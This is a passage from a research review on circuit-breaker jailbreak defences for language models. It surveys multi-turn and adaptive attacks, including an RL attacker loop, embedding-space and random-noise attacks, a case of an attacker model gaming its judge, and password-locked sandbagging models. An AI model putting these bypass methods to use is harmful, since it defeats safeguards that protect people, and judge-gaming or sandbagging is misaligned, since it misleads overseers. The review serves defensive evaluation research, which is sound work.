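They trained a small neural network as a probe to tell harmful representations from harmless ones, as in the June paper. The training data came from RR's own circuit-breaker and retain sets, with 2,400 requests and answers from each. On held-out single-turn text, the probe classified 99.9% of tokens correctly for the circuit-breaker model and 99.7% for the original. They appear to have split the data by token, so parts of the same answer could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the probe look somewhat more accurate than it was.

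The researchers kept the final answer fixed and varied the context before it. With only the last message as context, the probe usually labelled a much larger share of the answer's tokens as harmful than with the fuller conversation. The share tended to fall as they restored earlier turns, usually most sharply when they restored the first of them. When they replaced the whole conversation with a blunt statement of the harmful request, the share rose considerably in all five cases.

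This casts doubt on the June paper's premise that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack. Here the output is identical word for word, yet its representation moves from the region that RR was trained to disrupt towards the one it was trained to preserve. Some movement is unavoidable, because a language model's representations always reflect the preceding text. For the premise to hold, enough of the harmful signal must survive such changes, and in these five conversations it apparently did not. The harmfulness probes proposed in June 2024 were trained on the same data as RR, so they might well miss such answers too.

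The number of separate messages mattered less than their content. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put each conversation into a single user message, with the model's earlier replies included as plain text, the probe's readings hardly changed and four of the five prompts still worked. A defence therefore can't rely on spotting a long exchange, although the single message isn't a practical shortcut, since the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation. Hiding the model's earlier replies from the final answer made the answer look more harmful in some cases and made little difference in others, so the user's messages alone sometimes account for most of the effect.

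The evidence is limited to five conversations and one type of attack. All five attacks succeeded, so there is no comparison with conversations in which the circuit breaker worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the probe may respond to some other difference between its training text and Crescendo conversations, not to anything the model treats as harmfulness.

### Retraining on conversations

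If RR fails on conversations because it never saw any harmful ones in training, adding them should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, added harmful multi-turn dialogues to the circuit-breaker set for Llama-3-8B. Crescendo's ASR was then 10%, compared with 34% on the undefended model. ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful topic through people and things connected with it, had an ASR of 16.5%, compared with 58.5% on the undefended model. Crescendo's 34% on the undefended model is far below the 64.2% that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured, so the 10% can't be compared directly with their 54.2%.

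The trade-off was more over-refusal, with refusals on OR-Bench rising from 8% to 36%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to borderline text, such as a question about the health effects of an illegal drug, whose representations lie close to those of harmful text and get disrupted along with them.

X-Boundary keeps RR's two losses and adds a third to pull these groups apart. Training tends to move harmful text towards the representations of refusals, so the new loss pushes refusals away from borderline harmless text:

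L_sep = ReLU(cosine(r_new(refusal), r_orig(borderline)))

Like the rerouting loss, it reaches zero once the two vectors are at a right angle. With it, Llama's ASRs stayed at 10% for Crescendo and 16.5% for ActorAttack, while refusals on OR-Bench returned to 8%. The OR-Bench result makes the method look better than it is, because the method's borderline training examples come from the same source as OR-Bench. On PHTest, another set of harmless requests, refusals fell from 52% to 28.7%, still about twice the undefended model's 13.7%.

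Lu and colleagues also added the ingredients one at a time to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| In % | ActorAttack ASR | Crescendo ASR | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.0 | 62.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| RR with single-turn data | 63.0 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Multi-turn data added | 15.5 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| Borderline harmless data added | 15.5 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
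| Separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

Ordinary RR halved Crescendo's success here but did little against ActorAttack. Nearly all the remaining gain in robustness came from the multi-turn data. The borderline data and the new loss made the model more usable and, if anything, slightly easier to attack.

X-Boundary needed examples of harmful conversations, which came from a dataset published with ActorAttack, one of the attacks in the test. This reliance on attack examples brings the method closer to the adversarial training that circuit breakers were supposed to replace. But the protection also extended to Crescendo, so the model learned more than the style of one attack.

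Lu and colleagues also found that circuit breakers gave little protection against ActorAttack in a model trained to reason at length before answering. On this model, a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, circuit breakers lowered the attack's ASR only from 83.5% to 77.5%, even with the multi-turn data. X-Boundary lowered it to 34%. The researchers suggest that such models may organise their representations differently.

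Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) also altered the losses, and in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* they report reductions in ASR of up to 95% across several jailbreak benchmarks. In an outside comparison, *NEXUS* (Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences against Crescendo, ActorAttack and its own multi-turn attack. X-Boundary reduced attack success the most and circuit breakers the least. Lu and colleagues' own multi-turn results for X-Boundary come from existing attacks that were not designed to defeat it. The low ASR figures reported for circuit breakers in June 2024 likewise came from existing attacks not designed to defeat them.

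## October 2025 to 2026: what counts as a fair test of robustness

An existing attack may do badly against a new defence because the defence is strong or because nobody has adapted the attack to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that most published tests of language-model defences can't distinguish between these explanations. They adapted attacks to 12 defences, most of which had near-zero ASRs in their original papers, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them. Against circuit breakers, their ASR on HarmBench was 100%.

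The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Two of them, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had worked with Andy Zou on GCG, one of the attacks in the June 2024 evaluation.

### The case for a stronger attacker

Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where a tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They say they are studying only whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Encryption also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking it would take more than any existing technology can supply. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer that kind of security.

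Their other argument comes from the history of image classifiers, where researchers repeatedly published defences that others then broke with small variations on known attacks. Those researchers had automated attacks that were reliable and needed little compute, whereas attacks on language models are slower and less dependable. GCG, for example, runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. If such an attack fails, the tester has learned little about whether a better one would succeed.

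In one of their experiments, an attack succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The defence was MELON, which is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

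### How the attack on circuit breakers worked

The study used four kinds of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and manual attacks by people. The researchers chose whichever they expected to work best against each defence. They tested circuit breakers only with the reinforcement-learning attack.

In that attack, a language model without safety training writes the prompts. It first receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Each session then goes as follows:

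1. The attacker model writes a prompt and sends it to the defended model.
2. A scoring function combines the HarmBench judge's verdict with a measure of how likely the defended model finds a chosen harmful text.
3. The attacker model reads the answer and the score, then writes a new prompt, up to five in all.
4. The session counts at its best score, and training adjusts the attacker model towards the prompts that scored well.

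The attack uses the defended model's token probabilities but not its gradients, and it produces ordinary text. With 32 sessions for each request, the attacker gets at least 160 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 160 attempts would be over 99%. The 100% success rate is therefore compatible with a defence that stops the great majority of individual attempts.

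As in Geisler and colleagues' tests, the HarmBench judge helped to guide the search, so the attacker model could have learned to fool the judge instead of the defence. In the test of another defence, StruQ, the attacker model did something similar, raising its score just by repeating a string many times. The researchers say they checked all successful attacks by hand to rule this out, which makes the result more trustworthy than an automatic score alone. But they don't give the ASR of the same attack on a model without circuit breakers, so this experiment doesn't show how much RR slowed the attacker.

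### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. These were all prompt-injection scenarios, and none involved circuit breakers.

The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, whereas the search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer. The result therefore shows that a large, motivated crowd finds weaknesses that a single automated run misses, but not that a typical human attacker is better than the software.

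For circuit breakers, this is mainly another reason not to rely on automated tests alone. But human attackers are hard to include in a benchmark because their skill and effort vary so much.

### Do circuit breakers train on attacks?

Nasr and colleagues discuss circuit breakers and two prompt injection defences under the heading of training against existing attacks. They write that all three generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data. This doesn't match Zou and colleagues' June 2024 account, in which RR trains on harmful answers, not attacks.

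The 100% result stands whichever description is right, but the explanation for it changes. If circuit breakers had trained on known attacks, the natural explanation would be that they learned those attacks too narrowly. If they trained on harmful outputs, the failure suggests that an attacker can lead the model to harmful text through representations that the training data didn't cover. That would contradict the premise that harmful representations don't depend on the attack. The Crescendo conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined also suggest this, but Nasr and colleagues didn't look at the model's representations, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

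The criticism is still partly right after the description is corrected. In work on image classifiers, the most robust training method generated new attacks against the model as it learned, instead of using a fixed collection. RR also trains on a fixed collection of harmful text, and it doesn't search for the cases it handles worst. Developers could try adding such a search inside the model, which wouldn't require collecting any jailbreaks.

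In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (LIRA), Easley and Farquhar (2025) train a model to represent a harmful request in the way it represents a similar request that it answers safely. A second version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to produce representations that get past the defence and training the middle layers to block them. AdLIRA had a lower attack success rate than LIRA on all three models in their embedding-space tests, which supports the idea that searching for weaknesses during training helps.

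### Why the attacker's cost matters

A defence that a determined attacker can break may still be worth having. If it multiplies the number of attempts needed, it will stop people who give up early and give a company that watches for repeated suspicious requests more time to notice those who persist. A reader who commented on the Confirm Labs tests in July 2024 had asked for a measurement of this kind.

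Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors, which screen a model's inputs or outputs, are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, though limited. Detectors that read internal signals are also weak against determined attackers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that earlier detectors of this kind caught almost nothing once attackers optimised against them, though their own still caught 85% of attacks.

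Nasr and colleagues also report how many queries their evolutionary search needed. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the search succeeded on every prompt-injection task, with a median of 13 queries before the first success. With a detector called PIGuard, it succeeded on 71% of tasks, and the median rose to 46. The median leaves out the tasks on which the search failed, so it understates the extra work. A test that records only whether the defence can be broken would miss this improvement. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop that few developers would accept. Another defence, which repeats the user's instructions after the untrusted text, barely changed either the success rate or the number of queries.

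The argument from cost is weakest for models with public weights, because nobody sees the attempts an attacker makes on a private copy. Extra attempts matter more when the attacker has to use a company's service, where each attempt costs money and may attract attention. Even there, the cost may fall as attacks get more efficient.

Published comparisons give only a rough idea of how much more effort it takes to attack a model with circuit breakers. The REINFORCE attack by Geisler and colleagues succeeded less often against RR than against the original model at the same number of steps. This suggests that the attack became harder, but it doesn't measure how much more searching an attacker would need to reach the same success rate.

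### When every model fails

The embedding-space attack of July 2024 broke every model it was tested on, so it couldn't rank them. A simpler attack has since produced the same pattern. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds random noise to the input vectors of a request and retries with fresh noise until the model gives a harmful answer, without computing gradients. The attack succeeded on all 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, for each of six open-weight chat models.

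None of the six had circuit breakers, so the result is not direct evidence about RR. The noise might work mainly by disrupting refusal, and RR is supposed to interrupt a harmful answer even after refusal has failed. Someone would have to run the attack on a circuit-breaker model to find out whether RR stops it.

The attack success rate was 100% for both models, but the number of attempts needed differed. Dubey and colleagues needed an average of 1.8 attempts per request for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without noise, Llama had looked slightly safer, giving harmful answers to 8% of the requests, compared with Qwen's 13%.

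Their comparison with other attacks also shows how the number of attempts allowed can affect a ranking. On Qwen, the noise attack reached 100% with up to 160 attempts per request, while an optimised embedding-space attack reached 95% with 20. Within 20 attempts, the noise attack reached 93%. Dubey and colleagues say that extra runs didn't help the other attacks, but the two headline figures alone are still misleading about how the attacks compare with equal numbers of attempts.

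### Making the embedding-space attack weaker

Another way to compare models that all fail is to restrict the attacker until some attacks stop working. Easley and Farquhar tested LIRA this way, placing two restrictions on an embedding-space attack.

One test limits how many of the numbers in each input vector the attacker may change. Google's Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584 numbers per token, and the weakest attacker could change 112 of them, or 3.125%. The researchers varied the limit to produce attacks of different strengths, up to one that could change every number.

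The other restriction applies in every test, and the researchers call it essential. In each round, the attack ignores any number whose gradient is below a threshold, which is 0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B. Without this rule, the attack almost always succeeded against every defence they tried. They had considered limiting how far the vectors could move, but successful attacks hardly changed the vectors' length or direction, so such a limit would have had little effect.

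With full control of the vectors but with small gradients ignored, the results were:

| ASR in % | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 95.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| LIRA | 75.0 | 40.6 | 18.1 |
| AdLIRA | 49.2 | 28.1 | 9.6 |

The restricted attack reveals differences that an unrestricted one would hide. Circuit breakers helped substantially on two models and hardly at all on the third. The researchers trained these circuit-breaker models themselves, using settings close to the originals, so the figures don't apply directly to the models Zou and colleagues released.

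The gradient rule makes the ranking harder to trust. A defence can do well under it by making gradients small, even if an attacker who used those small gradients would still succeed. Schwinn and Geisler strengthened the 2024 attack partly by taking full-sized steps however small the gradient was, and this rule does the reverse. Every defence on a given model gets the same threshold, but the test still isn't neutral if the defences change the gradients by different amounts. The table shows which models resist this attack, and anyone with the weights could build a stronger one.

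Easley and Farquhar also tested an attack called PEZ, which replaces its optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens at every step, so it produces text. With ten tries per request on Gemma 2 9B, its ASR was 57.1% with no added defence, 22.2% with circuit breakers and 1.5% with AdLIRA. Circuit breakers gave more protection here than in the embedding-space test on the same model. For a company whose users can only type text, the PEZ result is more relevant.

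### Circuit breakers against fixed interventions

The strongest recent result in favour of circuit breakers comes from research on hidden capabilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They tried to recover the ability without the password by setting part of the model's internal activations to the values they take when the password is present. They used the same edit for every question.

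They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the edit closed:

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

The edit achieved 99% recovery on a model with only the password lock, but −11% when the researchers added RR, meaning it made the answers slightly worse. With RR in place, further training recovered at most 19%, and one block of optimised input vectors, shared by all questions, recovered at most 2%. The model still had the ability, since it answered almost as well as before when it received the password. Le and colleagues suggest that RR acts again each time the model runs, so later layers undo a fixed edit made earlier.

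This resistance doesn't extend to every fixed intervention, since the shared block of input vectors that Schwinn and colleagues optimised worked on nearly all new requests. The tasks are very different, however. Le and colleagues also note that embedding-space attacks tailored to each input break circuit breakers.

Their study also shows how a scoring rule can exaggerate an attack. On a circuit-breaker model released by another group, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the model's choice of answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. Anyone scoring only the answer letters would have concluded that the defence was broken, although RR was still disrupting much of the model's output, as it was designed to.

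### Budgets and judges in multi-turn tests

Multi-turn attacks are even harder to compare, because an attacker can add effort by lengthening the conversation, repeating messages or starting over. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests and varied each of these separately.

They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited all five to 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They also rescored the answers, counting a success only if three different judge models agreed. One of the models they tested was the ordinary Llama-3-8B, without circuit breakers:

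| ASR in % on Llama-3-8B | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges | Limited budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-In-The-Door | 93.1 | 88.7 | 25.2 | 22.6 |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 34.6 |
| XTeaming | 76.6 | 45.3 | 59.5 | 39.0 |
| Crescendo | 61.0 | 57.9 | 52.8 | 45.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 18.9 |

Foot-In-The-Door falls from first place to fourth, almost entirely because of the judges, while Crescendo rises from fourth to first. XTeaming depends much more on its budget, since it normally restarts with a new strategy when one fails. The three-judge rule probably misses some real successes. If each judge independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would agree on only 73% of them.

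These results help explain the gap between the two 2025 figures for Crescendo on the undefended Llama-3-8B, 64.2% from Bullwinkel and colleagues and 34% from Lu and colleagues. The 61.0% in the table is close to the higher figure. Cutting the budget lowers it by only about three points, so fewer exchanges are unlikely to explain the 34%. A stricter judge could explain more of the difference, but even the strictest setting here gives 45.9%. Other differences in how the two groups ran the attack probably mattered too.

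Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks. How an attack writes its messages affected success the most. The rules for revising a failed message, and for deciding when to retry or start again, had smaller effects. When they combined Crescendo's message writing with XTeaming's rules for revising and retrying, the new attack did better than both originals on 19 of 21 models. Their main comparisons don't include a circuit-breaker model, so it is unknown how well RR would resist the combined attack.
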